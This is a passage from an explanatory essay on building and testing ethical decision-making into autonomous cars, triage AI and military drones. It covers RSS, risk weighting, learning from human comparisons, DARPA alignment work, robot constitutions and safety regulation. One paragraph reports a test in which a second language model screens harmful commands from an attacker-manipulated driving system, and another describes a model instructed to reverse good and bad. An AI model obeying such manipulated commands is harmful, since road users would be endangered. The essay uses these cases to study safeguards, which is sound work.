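Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h. The car behind takes 0.2 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then 7.8 metres. If the car behind can count on only 4 m/s² of braking, perhaps because the road is wet, the distance is 16.3 metres. Whoever picks these assumptions decides how much danger is acceptable, even though RSS contains no weights for people.

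RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The car with a pedestrian in front and three cyclists alongside should therefore brake rather than swerve, however small the risk to the cyclists. This resembles the reading of the UN rules based on the word "cause", and it has the same drawback that a car can be blameless in a crash it could have made less harmful.

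In another design, from 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues gave an unmanned aircraft's software a ranked set of ethical principles. They then used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, to show that the aircraft would carry out an unethical plan only if all its other plans were worse. Unlike testing, which samples some situations, this kind of proof covers every situation in the model.

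The guarantee depends on what the software takes to be true. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes the machine in this work as choosing an ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If its sensors fail to detect people having a picnic in a field, it can land on them and the proof still holds.

Strict ranking also works better when outcomes are certain than when they are only risks. If avoiding danger to people ranks above making progress, the car will never overtake the cyclist, because overtaking always adds some risk. Designers can put a threshold in the rule, but they then have to justify it as they would a weight. The list of rules also gets long. Andrea Censi and colleagues, who built a ranked rulebook for driverless cars, gave an example with 15 rules and estimated that a city like Singapore would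 need about 200.

Townsend and colleagues write rules with stated exceptions, which they call "defeaters". One of their examples is a care robot for a person who may not want to take their medication. Respecting the person's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm, and the answer can depend on whether the medicine is critical and how urgently it is needed. The people involved settle the conflict in advance, and the robot only carries out their choice. A similar rule for a car might forbid crossing a solid line unless a vehicle is coming towards the car in its lane, and even then forbid crossing if somebody is on the shoulder.

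Such a rule is easy to read and argue about. A lawyer or a cyclist could ask why the exception mentions the shoulder but not the verge. Its weakness is that people have to think of the exceptions and put numbers on words such as "urgent" or "coming towards you" before software can use them, so they still make part of the moral choice by setting thresholds.

### Speed and inspection

| Design | Does it run in time? | What can an inspector read? |
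|---|---|---|
| Weighted risk scores | only with fast, parallel computing | the formulas and weights, but not how the network makes its predictions |
| Constraints in a controller | usually, if the car has an acceptable path | the limits and the price of breaking them |
| RSS | yes, it needs a few sums per vehicle | the formula and its assumptions |
| Verified ranking | yes for a short list of plans, since the proof comes beforehand | the ranking and what the proof covers |
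| Rules with exceptions | yes | the rules, the exceptions and the thresholds |
| Learned planner | yes, once trained | the reward and the limit, but not the reason for a particular choice |

Geisslinger timed the Munich prototype on one core of a laptop. It needed about 1.1 milliseconds per path without the ethical functions and about 2.7 with them. At the slower rate, 100 paths take 270 milliseconds, and predicting the movements of five road users and working out where they could legally go adds about 107. A new plan is due every 100 milliseconds, so the prototype was nearly four times too slow. The formula that combines the ethical principles accounts for only about 0.1% of the extra time, and most of the rest goes on estimating collisions and injuries. A computer can score the paths in parallel, so better hardware and faster code should close the gap.

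Inspection is the harder problem. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 machines built or designed to act ethically. It uses the philosopher James Moor's term "explicit ethical agent" for a machine whose moral premises can be found directly in its programming or reasoning. All the designs in the table except the last would probably qualify, but someone who finds a premise may not understand its effects. For example, anybody can read Suryana and colleagues' equal weights, but few would guess that they favour the closest pass.

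### Wrong numbers and hidden ones

As with the three cyclists, a small error in a risk estimate can change the choice. In the overtaking example, path A would be the best choice under equal weights if the cyclist's true risk were 16% lower than estimated. Geisslinger's planner accounts for uncertainty about where other people will go, but not for errors in the car's estimate of where they are now. In training, Li and Okhrin gave their system the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took, with some random error added. This made prediction easier than it would be on the road, where a car can't know those paths in advance.

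If an error as small as 16% can change the choice between two paths, the paths were nearly equally good, so the wrong one is only slightly worse. Errors that are always in the same direction are more serious. A car that regularly overlooks people in yellow jackets, like the vision system Koopman described, will regularly choose paths that endanger them, and the weights can't correct for that. A car that follows RSS or a ranking instead of using probabilities would have the same problem, because it also has to detect people before it can avoid them.

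Averages can distort the result even when every estimate is correct. Geisslinger's J_B divides the total risk by the number of road users detected. If ten people are standing safely on the pavement while the car overtakes the cyclist, the total for path B stays at 0.0014 but the average falls from 0.0007 to about 0.00012. The penalty for waiting doesn't change, so the presence of these bystanders means that this term allows six times as much risk to the cyclist for the same time saved. Tolksdorf and colleagues also divide by the number of other road users. Engineers do this to keep scores comparable between busy and empty streets. Dividing by a fixed number would avoid the problem.

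The severity figures are open to a different objection. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted their curves to real crashes, but they chose what the curves measure, which is the probability of an injury at or above a certain grade. Both a broken thigh bone and death meet that threshold, so a path with a 1% chance of breaking someone's thigh bone can score the same as one with a 1% chance of killing them. The researchers did this on purpose because they did not want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Their caution is understandable, but treating the two as equal is also a judgment, and many people would reject it.

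A defender can reply that every car's software implies some severity figures, even if nobody wrote them down. A carmaker whose software always keeps a metre from cyclists and half a metre from parked cars has implicitly compared a cyclist's injuries with scratched paint. If the figures are published, a doctor or a cycling group can correct them. That is a good reason to publish them, but it doesn't show that they are accurate to two decimal places.

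Learned planners may have no such figures to publish. Li and Okhrin at least state what their system's training penalised, but a network trained on human driving could favour the passenger as much as a weight of 1.3 would, without that figure appearing anywhere. Engineers can add a check with readable rules to such a network. RSS can reject proposed paths that come too close to something, and Suryana and colleagues designed their scoring to evaluate paths that other software has planned. The check can block the worst paths, but the network still generates the proposals, and a small, consistent bias toward the passenger could pass every time.

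Such a preference is also hard to spot by watching the vehicle. When Geisslinger compared the selfish and ethical planners within single scenarios, their paths looked almost the same. The difference for pedestrians and cyclists appeared only in the totals across scenarios.

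## Training systems on human judgements when experts disagree

Most people can watch two cars overtake a cyclist and say which did it better, though few could say how many centimetres of clearance the cyclist should get. Engineers can collect such comparisons and have software infer from them how much weight to give each factor, such as clearance, instead of setting the weights by hand. AI companies use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make chatbots more helpful.

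### From comparisons to scores

The method has three steps.

1. People see two actions in the same situation and pick the one they think is better.
2. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each action a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's picks as well as possible.
3. The system that will make the decisions practises in simulation, and training reinforces whatever earns it high scores.

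The second step usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If actions A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the probability that somebody prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is one, and 88% when the gap is two. Noothigattu and colleagues used a very similar curve for the Moral Machine, but they fitted a separate model to each visitor before averaging. Here, everyone's answers usually go into a single model.

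Pooling the answers hides disagreement. Suppose that 70 of 100 doctors would treat patient A first and 30 would treat patient B first. The model learns a gap of about 0.85 between the patients' scores. As with the Moral Machine's averages, the gap could be the same whether the profession was divided or hesitant. In the third step, the system learns to treat patient A first every time because A has the higher score, so the 30 doctors have no influence on what it does.

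### Two raters and no left turns

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, applied this method to crashes that a car can no longer avoid by braking. They wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 of them for testing. In each, the software receives 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction, and chooses whether to go straight, swerve left or swerve right. They counted the direction that would hit the fewest pedestrians as correct, which was left in 100 scenarios, straight on in 60 and right in 40.

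Two raters from a college population, who had never studied ethical theory, compared pairs of outcomes and chose the one that seemed more ethical. Scores learned from their choices made up 70% of the reward in training, and fixed safety scores made up the rest. After two million training steps, the software matched the rule in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). A car that always swerved left would have matched it in half of the full set of scenarios.

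Mbrice and colleagues blame the raters' moral instincts for the software's choices. They report that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering harm towards someone else, even when steering would have reduced casualties, and that the software learned this preference accurately. They conclude that the method learns ethics "as humans live it".

This explanation is doubtful. The software never swerved left, though it often swerved right, and a reluctance to redirect harm should apply equally to both sides. The rule also counted only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passenger to save them should have matched the rule more often. Mbrice and colleagues found that the reward model had overfitted, learning quirks of its small set of comparisons. Its scores levelled off while the real results kept getting worse. The low match may therefore be due as much to faulty training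 as to admiration for heroism, and at most it reflects the views of two people.

They then removed the raters and trained the software directly on rewards from the simulated environment. Its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. This isn't a fair comparison with the 42.5%, because it is the best result from a training curve and no whole number of successes out of 40 gives 90.3%. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the problem was in the human feedback or in how the training used it.

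But if the rule is already known to be "hit the fewest pedestrians", no training is needed. The software received the three pedestrian counts, so one line of code could have picked the smallest. Learning from people is useful when nobody can write the rule down, and then there are no known correct answers for calculating the percentage the software got right.

### Medics without an answer key

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, designed a programme called In the Moment for decisions of this kind. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, explained in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) that the usual tests of AI require people to agree on the right outcome, but experienced medics or commanders often disagree. The programme borrowed an idea from medical imaging, where radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places and software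 passes if its line falls within the range of theirs.

Unlike lines on a scan, a choice between two patients has no middle. If half of all medics would treat patient A first and half would treat patient B first, either choice falls within the spread, so the test is useless. The programme therefore looks at how a person tends to decide across many cases. It describes each person by decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies such as risk aversion or concern for fairness.

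In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published 62 medical triage scenarios for testing whether AI can take on such tendencies. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the options as high or low on one of six attributes, and at least one other researcher reviewed each label.

| Attribute | What somebody with a high score tends to do | Scenarios |
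|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | follow the rules even when an exception would save time or effort | 3 |
| Fairness | treat patients alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | choose the more predictable outcome, even if it is slightly worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | stay with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | favour patients who have behaved well | 12 |
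| Utilitarianism | try to save the most people | 21 |

These attributes can't all be high at once, because fairness, as defined here, means ignoring what patients have done, while moral desert means rewarding or punishing them for it.

Hu and colleagues described one attribute at a time to a language model and told it to decide like someone who was high or low on that attribute. To make the answers more stable, they asked five times for each setting and counted each answer given under the opposite setting as a vote against that option. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 picked the option labelled high 49% of the time without instructions and 83% when told to decide that way. For the option labelled low, the rate rose from 51% to 86%. A smaller model, Falcon, showed no clear improvement.

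The starting scores had to average 50%, because a model without a target gives the same answer whether the tester wants a high or a low one. The experiment therefore measures how well a model follows direction, not how well it performs triage.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing such settings side by side. In one example, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a target, the language model treats the thief first, but when set to high moral desert, it treats the other person first and cites their "moral merit".

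On Hu and colleagues' scenarios, four newer language models averaged between 66% and 75% with this kind of prompting. Size didn't help much, since a model with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 7 billion. Kaleido-XXL, a model that rates how far an action supports or opposes a given value, scored highest, at 82.6%. But it scored only 50% on fairness, the same as if it had ignored the target.

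### The nearest option

A language model that has to decide in character may still follow its own leanings. Researchers at Kitware, an American software company in the programme, therefore stopped asking it to decide. The model now only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic selects the option closest to the chosen profile. With scores s and targets t, the distance is

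d = √((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …)

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one attribute, in-group bias. An army medic has two patients, a soldier from the medic's own unit with serious internal injuries and an enemy with a severe thigh wound. Under the rules of engagement, the medic must treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. The language model scores each choice for in-group bias, giving 100 to treating the soldier and 0 to treating the enemy. If the target score is 90, the software chooses to treat the soldier, because that score is 10 points from the target and the other is 90 points away. Without a target, the model cited the rules of engagement and chose to treat the enemy.

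This method improved the average match with the targets by 31% compared with a model given no targets. It did less well on a harder test in Adams, Hu and colleagues' *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), choosing the right answer 55% to 59% of the time on moral questions from Reddit paired with profiles of up to six values, such as care, loyalty and authority. Its best result on a set of chatbot answers was 68.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The language models were small or are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

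The separate ratings let a reader see why the software chose an option and dispute the score. Once the model has rated the options, the software can match them to any profile without consulting the model again. But the ratings depend on which patients are present, so they can't be prepared in advance. Because making them takes time, the method suits triage better than emergencies on the road.

The arithmetic also exaggerates mild preferences. With scores of 100 and 0, every target above 50 leads to the same choice, so if a medic slightly prefers their own unit, the software will favour it every time in cases like this one. The 30 doctors lost their influence in much the same way.

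Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, avoid this by recording each attribute as a probability curve that shows how much a person's choices vary. Software can then draw from the curve, so a system modelled on a medic who favours comrades six times in ten will do so about as often. This copies the medic more accurately, but a wounded enemy might reasonably object to both the bias and the use of chance. The curves are also rough. Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 test questions per person for each scenario, but they used fewer and smoothed the results, which adds no information about the person.

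### Would medics hand over the decision?

DARPA measures success mainly by whether people would delegate to the system. In its original plan, triage professionals would read decisions without knowing whether they came from a person, an unadjusted algorithm or an aligned one, and then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025, added cyber security, and is meant to raise the preference for aligned systems over unadjusted ones from 60% to 85%.

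In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each person's tendencies on four attributes, including how much patients' own responsibility should count and whether to keep searching for casualties or stay with those already found. When participants had to choose between an aligned system and an unadjusted one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

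However, they had to pick one of the two, just as visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't choose to treat people equally. Someone who would never let software decide whom to treat still counts as preferring one of the systems. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead defines the target as the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI. Getting people to delegate those decisions would be a far more impressive achievement, and a forced choice between two systems can't measure whether they would.

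McVay and colleagues also found that people trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

British researchers ran a related trial in October 2025. Medics judged a "medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with theirs, and learned only afterwards that it was AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* from Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory. Dstl gave no results when it described the trial in March 2026.

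### Rules that software writes and amends

Another approach is to give a robot written rules in ordinary language, often called a constitution. This was impractical until recently because programs couldn't interpret a sentence such as "do not harm people", but language models can. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a Google DeepMind project, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used models to write the rules as well as interpret them.

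The process started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and another edited the picture to include it. The first model then proposed good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with a rule against the bad ones. To amend a rule, a model described a situation in which following it would be wrong, wrote an exception or a broader version, and repeated these steps.

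Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions by asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro whether various instructions violated them and comparing its answers with people's judgements. Without a constitution, the model judged whether each instruction was undesirable, and it agreed with people 83.6% of the time. The constitution that did best overall was almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, and raised agreement to 87.7%. Agreement was slightly higher, at 88.8%, with a two-rule constitution that appealed to the idea of a good person.

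The long constitution was much more useful when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution's rules. Agreement was 80.9% with the long constitution, compared with 61.3% with the two rules and 33.6% with no constitution. Detailed rules seem to protect mainly against a model that has gone wrong. But they are hard for people to review, and Sermanet and colleagues say people should review the rules before using them.

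Amendments didn't always help. Five rounds raised one generated constitution's average over the normal and reversed tests from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics from 75.1% to 67.7%.

An amendment can also settle a moral dispute without anyone noticing. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot following it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Under the model's amendment, the robot must minimise harm instead. That is sensible in an operating theatre, but on the road it could replace a duty not to redirect harm with a duty to cause the least total harm. The car would then swerve into the three cyclists if each had a 0.1 risk of injury.

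The tests were poorly suited to detecting such changes, because the researchers chose the preferred answer by vote where people disagreed. Some disagreements surfaced anyway. In a live demonstration, the software flagged cutting an egg as a violation of its rules protecting living things. Sermanet and colleagues decline to call this an error, since people disagree about it too.

### Language models and driving dilemmas

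Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch harmful commands from a driving system that an attacker had manipulated. The seven commands included hitting a pedestrian, driving off a bridge and ignoring a stop sign. The second model caught five of them without a constitution, and all seven when given certain constitutions or told to reason first and treat the situation as real. None of the commands posed a dilemma, so the result shows only that a language model can recognise obviously harmful commands.

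In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto compared 52 language models' judgements on dilemmas with the average human judgements from the Moral Machine. Proprietary models and the larger open ones were fairly close to the human averages. But newer versions weren't consistently closer than older ones, and many models put far more weight on certain principles than people did.

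That exaggeration could have the same cause as the doctors' lost votes. A model that learns to give the more popular answer may give it nearly every time, even if the public is split 60 to 40. Language models are still too slow to steer a car in the last second before a crash, but engineers can use them beforehand to label training data or judge planned manoeuvres. The exaggeration could then spread to the faster software in the car.

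### Copying an expert

Systems usually learn from the judgements of people their developers could recruit. Two college raters shaped the Ethical Decision Head, and McVay and colleagues' participants came from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii. The wounded, who have the most to lose, had no say in the attributes or the profiles.

Some of the attributes shouldn't guide treatment. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat the wounded. Software with a target of 90 for in-group bias would break the law of war whenever it put a comrade ahead of an enemy in greater need. Basing that target on a respected medic's bias doesn't justify it.

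The best argument for training software to copy a trusted expert is that the expert has earned that trust. A good medic's choices may reflect years of experience that nobody can turn into rules. Colleagues who know the medic can also predict what the software will do and plan around it. When two choices are equally defensible, predictability may be all anyone can reasonably ask for.

But a profile copies the medic's priorities without the skill. Software could give the same priority to saving the most lives and still miss internal bleeding that the medic would have spotted. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues formally that whether to delegate depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are and which actions it can take, as well as on whether it shares your values. Trusting a system with every kind of problem would require a nearly perfect match in values and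 complete confidence in its beliefs.

People are also poor judges of when to delegate. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people tend to trust AI too much in grave decisions, and that systems should sometimes discourage this trust. A system that agrees with its user could make the problem worse by giving the user less reason to check it. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the goal as AI that people are willing to trust and would "not be foolish" to trust. The delegation tests measure only whether people are willing to trust the AI. To find out whether that trust is foolish, researchers would also have to check the diagnoses and what happened to the patients.

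Personal profiles would be harder to defend in cars than in military medicine. A medic's patients can at least hold the medic and the army to professional duties. A car that copied its owner's attributes would work like Contissa and colleagues' knob, except that the owner would set the car's ethics through a questionnaire instead of a dial. Pedestrians would face a different policy from each passing car.

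Profiles of individual decision-makers are easier to justify for choices that the law and medical ethics leave open. For example, experienced medics disagree about whether to keep searching for casualties or stay with the ones already found, and neither answer wrongs anybody. An army could let software follow the medic's own tendency on this choice, while fixing the order of treatment by medical need for everyone.

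## Testing whether a system follows the norm

An army that sets the order of treatment by medical need still has to check that its software follows that order. A carmaker likewise has to check that its cars comply with the EU's ban on putting passengers ahead of people outside the car. Testers won't learn much from watching a car pass a few cyclists, because Geisslinger's selfish and ethical planners produced almost the same path in any single scenario.

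### Simulator, track and street

Under its new rules, the UN expects manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News (2026). Simulation is the only method that lets testers stage thousands of dilemmas and count who gets hurt. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated people and sensors are, so the rules also require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible.

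Track testing adds real brakes and tyres, with dummies in place of people. UN Regulation No. 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane. In one of its track tests, the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, which the test car must avoid hitting. In another, the car drives towards a manhole lid or a small branch and must not brake harder than 5 m/s². Needless emergency braking endangers whoever is behind, so a good test has to detect false alarms as well as missed hazards.

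Road tests come last, after the car has passed on the track. The approval authority chooses the route and the time of day, and testers change the car's appearance as little as possible so that other drivers behave normally around it. Testers can't stage a dilemma among people who haven't agreed to take part, so these tests mostly check ordinary driving. The samples are also small. The regulation sets a minimum of ten encounters with stop-and-go traffic, and a car that mishandled 26% of them would still handle all ten correctly about one time in 20.

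Deaths are far too rare to measure by road testing alone. A footnote in the EU's regulation on driverless vehicles suggests one death per 10 million hours of driving as an acceptable level. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet that level, a carmaker would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. At an average of 40 km/h, that is 1.2 billion km, several times what Waymo had driven by the end of 2025.

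Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, explain that the figure is only an example and that a manufacturer may count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead. The choice can matter a good deal, because if two vehicles cause the same number of deaths per kilometre, one that averages 20 km/h causes half as many per hour as one that averages 40 km/h.

### The safety case

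No single test is enough, so the manufacturer has to combine the results of several tests in a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting of the UN's new rules said that they rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods with pass marks.

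Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car doesn't put passengers ahead of people outside. It could argue that the claim holds if the planner weighs everyone's risk equally and the sensors detect pedestrians reliably. The evidence might be the weights in the code, detection tests that include people in yellow jackets, and total injuries inside and outside the car across thousands of simulated scenarios. A critic can then challenge a specific step. For example, if all the detection tests took place in daylight, the evidence would be true but wouldn't support the claim at night.

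Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly investigates vehicles already on the road. Consumer Reports wants either the regulator or independent experts to check the claims. That seems the minimum, because the manufacturer chooses the scenarios, and a reviewer who checks only the submitted results won't notice which scenarios were left out. In October 2026, the UN's experts listed how to test whether a safety case is adequate among the questions needing further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

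### A careful driver in numbers

Regulation 157 also includes a numerical model of the competent and careful human driver. In the model, the driver is on a motorway when a car in the next lane starts to move across. The driver notices once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and needs another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds.

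If the regulation's imaginary human driver would avoid a crash, the automated car must avoid it too. Otherwise the crash is classed as unpreventable. Suppose the automated car is closing on another car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The imaginary driver needs 2.36 seconds to avoid a crash: 1.15 seconds to react, about 0.3 seconds for the brakes to build up, and 13.9 ÷ (2 × 7.6) seconds for braking. A computer with the same brakes and a delay of 0.2 seconds needs 1.41 seconds. If the danger appears two seconds before impact, the crash therefore counts as unpreventable, although the computer could have prevented it. The regulation includes an expectation that automated systems will avoid some of these crashes, but the human model doesn't require them to.

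The regulation offers a second model, of a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes gently at first, at up to 4 m/s², and harder only when a crash is close. Mobileye's RSS formula can serve as a third model.

| Model | When it brakes | How hard |
|---|---|---|
| First UN model | 1.15 s after the other car leaves its normal path, if the time to collision is under 2 s | 7.6 m/s² |
| Second UN model | as soon as the risk starts to grow | up to 4 m/s², or 6 m/s² in an emergency |
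| RSS | when the gap falls below the minimum distance, after a chosen response time | at least a chosen minimum |

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) checked both UN models against real drivers. The researchers took 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers during everyday driving. In each, another vehicle had cut in and the driver had braked just in time. The researchers reconstructed the scene, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

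The comparison is slightly unfair to the first model, since a set of near-crashes includes only drivers who avoided a crash. The researchers who selected the cases had also excluded distracted drivers. But the model is meant to represent an attentive, skilled driver, and a regulator that relied on it would excuse crashes that ordinary attentive people avoided. Relying on the second model could produce cars that brake whenever a nearby vehicle drifts slightly. The regulation states that "guidance can be taken" from the two models but does not specify which should prevail when their results differ.

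Neither model includes steering, so a car that swerved into the three cyclists would be compared with an imaginary driver who could only brake in the lane. In effect, the equations treat braking in the lane as the right choice. That is usually sensible on motorways, for which they were written, but anyone who adapts them to city streets will adopt the same assumption.

### Scoring a drone's ethics

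*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that scores an autonomous system's ethics as well as its skill. DARPA funded the work, and several of the researchers are at Kitware. The test starts from five principles that a Pentagon advisory board recommended in 2019: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

Nobody can measure directly whether a drone is "responsible", so REBAR divides the principles into 43 key attributes, such as object detection. It divides those into 121 behaviours, such as detecting the objects that matter to the task, and the behaviours into 135 observables, which a computer can read from a simulation's records. One observable is whether the drone recognises a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. A test engineer describes a scenario in ordinary language, a language model turns this into simulator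 settings, and other software generates up to tens of thousands of variations.

Each observable also has a difficulty between 0 and 100. For recognising vehicles, a table gives ratings for the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, and the lowest of the four is the difficulty. In one example, the drone flies at 3,000 metres, five hours from solar noon, in fog of level 2 and rain of level 1. The light rain has the lowest rating, 20, so the test's difficulty is 20. Diller and colleagues reason that a success can certify a drone only up to the easiest condition it faced.

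This rule is cautious, but it discards a lot of information. By the same table, a flight at 6,000 metres through the thickest fog, eight hours from noon, has a difficulty of only 10 if it isn't raining, the same as a flight at 500 metres at noon on a clear day.

When a drone passes an observable, its score is the observable's difficulty, adjusted slightly for how well the drone did. If it fails, it gets no score for that observable. The score at each higher level is the lowest score among the successes, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of observables passed. Diller and colleagues illustrate this with two runs.

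| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable 1, difficulty 30 | pass | fail |
| Observable 2, difficulty 80 | pass | pass |
| Observable 3, difficulty 50 | pass | pass |
| Behaviour A (observables 1 and 2) | 30 | 80 |
| Behaviour B (observable 3) | 50 | 50 |
| Key attribute (behaviours A and B) | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 66.7% |

The average score for the attribute is (30 + 50) ÷ 2 = 40, and the average confidence is 83.3%.

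The drone did worse in the second run, but its score rose from 30 to 50 because the failure removed the lowest number from the average. If it had failed the easiest observable both times, it would have averaged 50. If a failure counted as zero, the average would be 15. Diller and colleagues report scores and failures separately so that readers can see both how hard the successful tasks were and how often the drone failed. This works as long as people read both, since a buyer who ranked drones by score alone would reward the ones that fail easy tests.

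Confidence is also flawed because it treats observables as interchangeable. If all 135 counted equally, a drone that always failed the one about sparing bystanders could still have an overall confidence above 99%. The results for separate attributes are therefore more useful than any total.

### Spotting civilians and ignoring them

Diller and colleagues tested a simulated four-rotor drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks what it finds. They ran it in 215 configurations with 12 levels of difficulty, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, how many civilians were present and how close they were.

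The drone recognised enemy vehicles, civilians and other objects well, and it usually completed its mission. But its confidence scores for not marking targets near civilians were low, even at low difficulty. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be.

This result is useful because it distinguishes two failures that look alike from outside. A drone that endangers bystanders because it can't see them needs better cameras, but this one could see them and marked the target anyway. It probably did so because its listed conditions for marking a target are sufficient certainty, views from several angles and a consistent label, none of which concerns who is standing nearby. Anyone who read those conditions could have predicted the result. A test like this would be much more useful for a learned system, whose conditions nobody can read.

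### Is fog a moral difficulty?

The trial's settings at least included civilians. REBAR's example table contains only light, weather and altitude, which make a vehicle harder to see but don't make the choice about it harder. The table would give a radar beside a busy playground at noon a difficulty of 10, the lowest possible. That radar is easy to recognise, but the choice about it is morally much more troubling than the choice about a radar in an empty field in fog.

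A defender of the table could reply that fog matters morally because it makes mistakes more likely. If the norm is to identify a target before attacking it, fog makes the norm harder to follow, and a tester needs to know whether the drone still follows it. This is a fair defence of the table as a measure of how hard it is to comply, but the table doesn't measure how hard it is to know what one ought to do.

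Difficulty that comes from how close the options are would be awkward to score. For someone who counts total harm, 0.5 and 0.6 expected injuries are closer than 0.5 and five, so a tester could rate the first choice as harder. But as the options get closer, informed people are more likely to disagree about the answer, and the tester has less justification for marking either one wrong.

REBAR lets the end user adjust the tables, which gives that user control over the scores. If a user changed the rating for light rain from 20 to 60, the fog would set the example flight's difficulty at 30, and the drone would get a higher score without having improved. An approval authority could prevent this by fixing the tables and publishing them before the test.

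*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes calculating the weights of ethical measures from data while a military simulation is running. A commander approves the measures beforehand and chooses among the best options afterwards. During the simulation, software gives more weight to measures that help to tell situations apart. In the paper's own example, casualties are high in every scenario, so they hardly vary and the software should give them less weight. That may help to rank the options, but it is dangerous because if every option would kill many people, the commander needs to know that above all.

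The first of their three formulas also seems to do the opposite of what they intend. They say a measure deserves little weight if it varies equally under every course of action, but the formula weights measures by their entropy, which is highest when the variation is equal. With two courses of action, a measure that varies equally under both would get 68% of the weight, and one whose variation is split 90 to 10 would get 32%. Automatic weights still depend on somebody's choices, and those choices can be harder to spot than a number in a table.

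### Agreement and rightness

LaCroix and Luccioni think that no benchmark can measure how ethical a machine is (*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, 2022). A benchmark is a set of data plus a way to score a system against it. When researchers score a system against the Moral Machine, they measure how closely it agrees with the average visitor to that website. That agreement doesn't show that a car ought to act on those visitors' opinions.

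A computer's labels for photographs of cats can be checked against the correct ones. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers like these. Some think that moral claims express attitudes and can't be true or false, while others think that they are all false. Dilemmas make especially poor tests. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix argues that philosophers invent them to bring out conflicts between principles, so using one as a test question with a right answer misunderstands its purpose.

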